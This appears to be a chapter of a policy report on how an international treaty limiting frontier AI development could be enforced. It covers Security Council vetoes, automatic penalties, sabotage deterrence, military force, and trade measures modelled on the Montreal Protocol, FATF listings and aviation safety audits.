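No agency has the authority to find a state in breach of an AI treaty, so the referral process would lack its first step. Even if governments created such an agency, the United States and China could veto any sanctions over their own companies, as could the United Kingdom and France, which host fewer leading developers. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on decisions under Chapter VII. Amending the Charter would require ratification by all five permanent members.

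The veto also protects the permanent members' friends, such as Syria and Iran, which have no veto of their own. The Council could realistically punish only a state that had no permanent member behind it, such as a small country that had attracted a developer by promising not to apply the treaty. Punishing such a state would be useful because it would make it harder for developers to avoid the treaty by relocating. But many governments would resent a treaty that could punish the small country but not the two largest AI powers.

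Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate after every veto, normally within ten working days. This would at least make the permanent member that cast the veto explain itself in public. The Assembly can also recommend that members impose sanctions, but it cannot order them to.

Even without a veto, the Council would probably be too slow to stop a training run. In 2006, it imposed its first sanctions on Iran 322 days after the referral. In that time, a developer could have finished three of the 100-day training runs estimated earlier.

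The Council is more likely to act against non-state groups that all five permanent members fear, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution could require governments to criminalise the theft of frontier model weights or their use to build biological weapons. The major powers might accept it because it would not restrain their own developers.

### Penalties agreed in advance

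If a penalty needs a vote after the breach, the violator's allies get a second chance to block it, as Russia and China did for Syria. Snapback removed that chance by making the penalty the default. Under an AI treaty, a state found in breach could similarly lose its vote and its access to other members' test results automatically, unless the parties voted to spare it. These penalties are modest, but the treaty's secretariat could carry them out without the Council.

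The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It gives more power to a 15-member council. All five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats, but a simple majority would decide whether a party had violated the treaty, so eight governments could outvote the United States and China together. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify the matter. The council could then demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. This voting rule solves the veto problem within the treaty, but it also gives the United States and China a strong reason not to join.

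Other proposals would prevent a breach instead of punishing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to employers deducting income tax from wages, which leaves the tax office less to recover later. Manufacturers would build limits on training into chips, or governments would require buyers to hold a licence. Seizing chips and fining data centres would remain as a fallback. A built-in limit would work without a vote unless someone disabled it. But many of the hardware features are not ready, and whoever controlled the licences could use them against rivals. The approach would also be less effective against a country that learned to make its own advanced chips, which China is trying to do.

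### Resuming development and mutual sabotage

If one state breaks a limit on AI development, the others can respond in kind without anyone's permission. But only states with frontier developers could make this threat, and carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

States have responded to another country's weapons both by leaving an arms control treaty and by loosening its limits. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking their treaty on intermediate-range missiles and left it in 2019, after which neither side had to observe the limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 let parties raise their limits if an outsider built larger ships. After Japan refused to say what it was building, Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938. An AI treaty could similarly let its parties match a violator's training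 runs while keeping the inspections. Each round of matching would still bring more capable models, so this would work better if the original limit were set well below the danger level.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers already deter each other without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks, then, if those failed, by striking data centres. Since each government knows this, none should try. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

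Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it does not depend on a UN vote. But a government may not know whether a rival's large training run is a bid for dominance or a routine product upgrade, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. The sabotage may also fail without the attacker knowing. If AI progress is gradual, no single training run will obviously justify an attack, and if it is sudden, the attack may come too late. Inspections and an incident channel would make deterrence less dangerous by reducing false alarms, so deterrence works better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

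### Force and the risk of war

Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, any party with credible evidence that another state was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. The target could be a state that had left the treaty or never joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the treaty's council would review the attack afterwards. Parties should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, but they could skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government could probably claim this exception almost every time, because the drafters justify early attacks by the speed of the threat.

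The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except with the Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The drafters rely on self-defence, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Parties could not override the Charter by agreement, because it prevails over other treaties, and a state outside the treaty would not have agreed to its terms. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Council unanimously condemned the attack.

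The drafters consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Anyone who agrees may accept a considerable risk of conventional war to prevent its creation. They may also argue that a believable threat need not lead to an attack, as Syria's surrender of its chemical weapons suggests. But Syria was weak and had no nuclear weapons, whereas attacking American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. The parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a government under attack would hardly agree that the attack was justified. Governments that doubt the danger would also suspect that the clause was a pretext for crippling a competitor.

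Military force can also lead a state to shut inspectors out. Iran has told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency does not know the exact location of one Iranian enrichment plant, near Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament have also debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody outside Iran can now verify what remains after the strikes. Supporters of the strikes can fairly answer that Iran had obstructed inspectors for years before June 2025, and that bombs damaged plants that sanctions had not closed.

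Iraq responded to the Osirak attack by expanding its nuclear work in secret. An AI developer could hide its most important asset, a model's weights, much faster by copying them to another site before an attack. The attack might then destroy a data centre that inspectors were watching but leave the model intact.

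## Trade restrictions and loss of market access

A government can also respond to a breach by closing its market to the offending state, without a Security Council vote. This has worked mainly against states that needed the trade more than the countries restricting it did. Frontier AI is a harder case because the United States and China supply most of the leading models, and other countries want to buy them.

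### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

From 1 January 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs and halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, from states that had not joined. From 1993 they also had to stop exporting them to those states, under UNEP's *Article 4*. They later banned imports from non-parties of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and spray cans.

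The protocol also allowed for a wider ban on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) reports that the parties decided in 1993 that this ban was not yet feasible, but kept the option open.

The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with states outside the treaty, but exempted any state that the parties found had met the same limits and supplied the data to prove it. This exemption made it harder to call the ban a punishment for refusing to sign. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992, and scholars often name the trade ban as one of its reasons. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Cheaper substitutes and the treaty's payments to poorer countries also encouraged states to take part.

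The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 with $240 million, and donors have since paid in more than $4 billion. The fund covers the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries. An Indian refrigerator maker, for instance, could get a grant to convert its production line. Developing countries also got about ten more years than rich ones to meet most of the treaty's deadlines.

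A committee of ten parties handles suspected breaches. It can act on a complaint from another party, a concern raised by the secretariat, or a report from the state that is struggling to comply. The committee seeks an amicable solution and sends its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's rights under the treaty. Those rights include trade with other parties, so a member that breaks the rules can be treated like a non-party.

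### Russia's late phase-out

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry, along with the obligation to close it down by 1 January 1996. It stayed within the limits until then only because its economy had collapsed. In May 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline. It asked for up to five more years, money, and no further limits on its exports, arguing that the end of the Soviet Union was beyond its control.

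The parties gave no formal extension. In December 1995 they allowed Russia to keep exporting to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, as long as nobody there resold the chemicals abroad. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* does not expressly ban other exports, and Werksman doubted whether it imposed a ban at all, but Russia acted as though it did and restricted what it sold to developing countries. The decision also recommended foreign aid, on condition that Russia settled any questions about its reports.

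Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that a single objection did not prevent consensus under the practice of these meetings, and the meeting adopted the decision. Under that practice, Russia alone could not have blocked the agenda of the autonomous weapons conference in November 2026.

Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the aid came through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that works with the World Bank and UN agencies. The GEF paid in stages. The first grant was $8.6 million, the second depended on satisfactory answers to the committee's questions, and the third stage came to $31.3 million, according to the GEF. Some of Russia's trading partners also helped clarify its import and export figures for 1996, so the committee could check what Russia had reported.

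Russian consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. In 1998 the parties cautioned Russia that they would consider trade measures to cut off the supply if it missed its new targets (UNEP's *Decision X/26*). Russia missed the targets for 1999 and 2000, but UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* reports that it had stopped producing and consuming the chemicals by 2001. The World Bank paid $17.3 million to seven Russian companies after confirming that their plants had closed, and planned to monitor them for five years (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*).

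Russia therefore finished about five years late, roughly the delay it had asked for. Werksman expected the aid to matter more than the vague export limits, and the later payments support his view. The trade ban probably also helped by discouraging Russia from leaving the treaty, since it would have lost its customers in developing countries, which could legally buy CFCs for years to come. Smugglers also evaded the controls. By one estimate that Werksman cites, they brought as much CFC into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 as EU factories could legally make.

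### The CFC-11 emissions

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Manufacturers once used this gas to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol had banned it for nearly all uses since 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that the rate of leakage is uncertain, which makes new production hard to measure.

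The rise was large enough to matter. According to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, constant emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would leave 170 parts per trillion of CFC-11 in the air in 2080. The air contained about 230 parts per trillion in 2018.

Measurements from Montzka's remote stations could place the source only in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese factories had admitted to using CFC-11, and *The New York Times* published similar findings. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The region accounted for around 60% of the global increase, according to *A renewed rise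 in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Researchers have not located the source of the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial areas.

Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka's team found that the world emitted about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 tonnes (26%) less than in 2018 and close to the average for 2008–2012. A separate study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to roughly their earlier level.

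Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from monitoring, exposure or the threat of punishment. Without the air measurements, other governments would have had only China's own reports, which showed no such production. Much of the fall came before Rigby's team published the location of the source, so publication cannot explain that part. General suspicion and the factory visits seem to have been enough to make the Chinese government act. The parties never formally found China in non-compliance and did not restrict its trade. They could have done so, and the Multilateral Fund could have withheld money, but there is little evidence that either threat was decisive.

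Punishment mattered more inside China, where officials inspected more than a thousand companies and closed illegal plants. In 2020 a court jailed the head of a company that had used CFC-11. Exposure probably prompted the government to act, and it then penalized companies.

The treaty succeeded, but slowly, because producers had about six years before anyone reported the rise. The response then took about one year. In 2021–2022, eastern China still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. The protocol lets factories use such chemicals as raw materials for other products, so emissions alone do not prove a breach. An AI treaty would have no equivalent of the air samples used to detect these emissions.

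### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) makes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is not a UN body, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. IPS Journal cites the FATF's creation in 1989 as an example of how quickly governments can build an institution when they focus on a problem. About 200 countries and territories have since promised to apply the FATF's rules.

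In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other countries read a government's laws, then visit to see how well those laws work. FATF publishes the report. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve before FATF places it on the grey list, where it agrees to a plan of reforms and FATF monitors it more closely. The black list is for the most serious cases and had three members in 2025: North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks to all three and to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

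FATF doesn't ask anyone to stop doing business with a grey-listed country, but banks may stop anyway. Extra checks on a customer in that country take time, and a mistake can lead to a large fine, so the bank may close the account. Private firms therefore penalize the country without any government having to vote for it, which is the main difference from the peer reviews that carry no penalty.

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They used data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Some of this drop may reflect other problems, because a government that neglects its banking laws may also manage its economy badly. In a 2016 study of payment messages between banks, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed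 countries received up to 10% fewer payments, while the number they sent hardly changed.

Listing has a clearer effect on laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing up to standard faster than unlisted ones, especially if they depended heavily on international capital. But passing a law is the easiest part of compliance. FATF reported in 2022 that countries' average compliance with its technical standards had risen from 36% to 76% in ten years, but many still did badly at catching criminals. A government threatened with being put on an AI list could likewise pass an exemplary law and leave the regulator without staff.

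FATF also treats strong states more gently. Its 2016 evaluation of the United States found serious gaps in the country's rules for identifying companies' real owners, yet FATF has never grey-listed it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not put it on the grey list or the black list by the end of 2025, although Ukraine had asked it to.

### Airlines from states that fail an audit

Air safety enforcement is divided in a similar way. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited how well each government supervises its airlines. It publishes the results and can warn of a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground aircraft. National governments can refuse entry to foreign aircraft. The UN aviation treaty requires them to accept another state's safety certificates only if that state's standards are at least as strict as the international minimum.

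If a country fails a US safety assessment, the United States stops its airlines from adding routes. The European Union bans individual airlines or all airlines from a country. In 2015, auditors from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, found that Thailand had licensed airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand that December. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the United States relied on its own inspectors' judgement and did not restore full access until April 2025.

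The European rules do not automatically shut out a careful company when its government fails, and this feature would suit AI well. When the EU banned Kazakhstan's airlines in 2009, it let the national carrier, Air Astana, keep flying with some restrictions because the company met the standards.

| Regime | Who judges | Who imposes the cost | What the target loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the Parties | Parties' governments | Trade in the chemicals and some products; aid |
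| FATF | Member governments | Mostly banks and investors | Capital and payments |
| Air safety | ICAO and national regulators | National governments | New routes or all flights |

### What governments could close to AI companies

The European Union already has strong power over frontier developers through access to its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

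These powers apply to foreign companies, but mainly for models they offer in Europe. A developer can avoid them by withholding a model from the EU, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024. The powers would also do little about a model that causes harm during testing in California.

Macron's proposal in Bridgetown, to make acceptance of the Paris Call a condition of market access, would spread this approach to other countries. The Call is too heavily qualified for a customs officer or regulator to tell whether a company such as Google had failed to comply. Governments would first have to turn its principles into specific requirements, such as testing by an approved institute and a 24-hour contact for incidents. They could then copy the Air Astana exception and admit any company that met those requirements, even if its own government rejected the treaty.

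Restricting chip sales is a more powerful measure because developers need chips before they have a product. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A treaty could make such controls work like the ozone treaty's trade ban, by allowing chip sales only to countries that register their large data centres. But the present controls serve American strategy rather than a common rule. The United States has changed them repeatedly for commercial and diplomatic reasons, and buyers have less reason to meet conditions they expect to change.

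Governments could also require AI companies to carry insurance before selling to hospitals or power companies. Under a UN-hosted convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil already needs proof of insurance to enter a party's ports, even if it flies the flag of a state outside the convention. A similar rule for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect AI companies' safeguards. However, insurers have few past losses from which to set premiums, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Public procurement is simpler, since a ministry can refuse to buy an untested model without a new law, but it affects only the state's own purchases.

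### Who depends on whom

A company will accept a condition of market access if complying costs less than losing the market. Suppose a developer makes 20% of its profit in the countries that impose a rule. It should comply if the rule would cost 5% of its total profit, but leave if it would cost 25%. Leaving costs more when more countries impose the rule. If the developer's home government orders it not to comply, complying could cost it its home market or its export licence.

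A trade ban can also hurt the countries that impose it. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked because the main producers of CFCs had joined the treaty, and countries outside it depended on those producers more than the producers depended on them. If Finland, Kenya and Singapore banned AI models from non-parties while the United States and China stayed out of the treaty, the three countries would lose access to almost all the best models, and their own companies would probably be the first to object.

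A country that supplies AI can also cut off foreign customers, as the United States did in June 2026. Trump, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the company disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). European leaders did not threaten to shut out American companies in return. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron led talks at the G7 summit days later on getting access through "trusted partners". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe was becoming a leading market for industrial AI. American companies do want European customers, but a seller can wait for a sale more easily than a customer can replace the only supplier of something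 it needs.

Trade pressure on the United States or China may fail because both can retaliate. Under the 15% global minimum tax agreed in 2021, countries could collect extra tax from multinationals that paid too little elsewhere. Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors. That June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the system. China has similar power through rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. After China announced wide export controls on them in October 2025, the two countries agreed a truce that paused the Chinese controls and suspended one of the American export rules.

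The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also have leverage, because they make equipment, chips and memory that both the United States and China need. Together they could slow almost any frontier developer. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and Dutch machines contain American parts, so these governments are unlikely to use their leverage against the United States. They would more plausibly use it, with American support, against a third country that sheltered developers from the rules.

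Europe is trying to become less dependent on foreign technology. At a conference in December 2026, von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Eight European groups, including Mistral AI and ASML, promised joint projects at the same conference. If Europe gains good alternatives to foreign models, it will lose less by refusing an unsafe one, and it will also have national champions to protect.

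### Protectionism, trade law and poorer states

A safety rule can easily become a way to keep out competitors. In 1995 some of the developing countries that argued for tighter limits on Russia's exports were competing with Russia for customers. In June 2026 France announced an initiative to steer large European buyers towards European technology suppliers, and said it would replace the American firm Palantir with a French rival, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*. France's stated reason was independence, not safety. An American company would reasonably distrust a French safety test announced in the same week. Using independent testers and holding domestic companies to the same requirements would answer much of this objection, provided that European developers sometimes failed the test too.

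World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import bans and discrimination between members, but allow exceptions for protecting health and essential security. In 1998 the WTO's judges rejected an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, because the United States had applied it unfairly. They accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States had tried to negotiate and agreed to accept equally effective methods of protecting turtles. No state has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. An AI treaty that admitted compliant companies from non-parties would have a better defence than one that shut out whole countries. However, online access to a model may count as a service, and countries have made different commitments to open their services markets.

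Retaliation is a more immediate danger than a WTO case. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a losing state can block a final ruling by appealing. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A government could credibly threaten to exclude an American model only if it were willing to accept such retaliation.

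Market penalties fall hardest on countries with little bargaining power, so poorer states have the best grounds for complaint. Barbados spent four years on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, until February 2024. When banks withdraw from a small country, migrants pay more to send money home, and the cost falls on families who had no say in the banking laws. If AI exporters cut off a country for failing to supervise data centres, its clinics and schools could lose useful tools even though the country had no frontier developer.

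Supporters of market penalties can reply that an AI accident may also hurt poor countries most, and that an unenforced rule would not protect them. That is a reason to help these countries comply before restricting their trade, as the ozone treaty did with its fund and longer deadlines. An AI treaty could pay for a testing institute and let members use other countries' test results in the meantime. It could also limit any ban to large chip shipments, which would not affect ordinary use of AI models.
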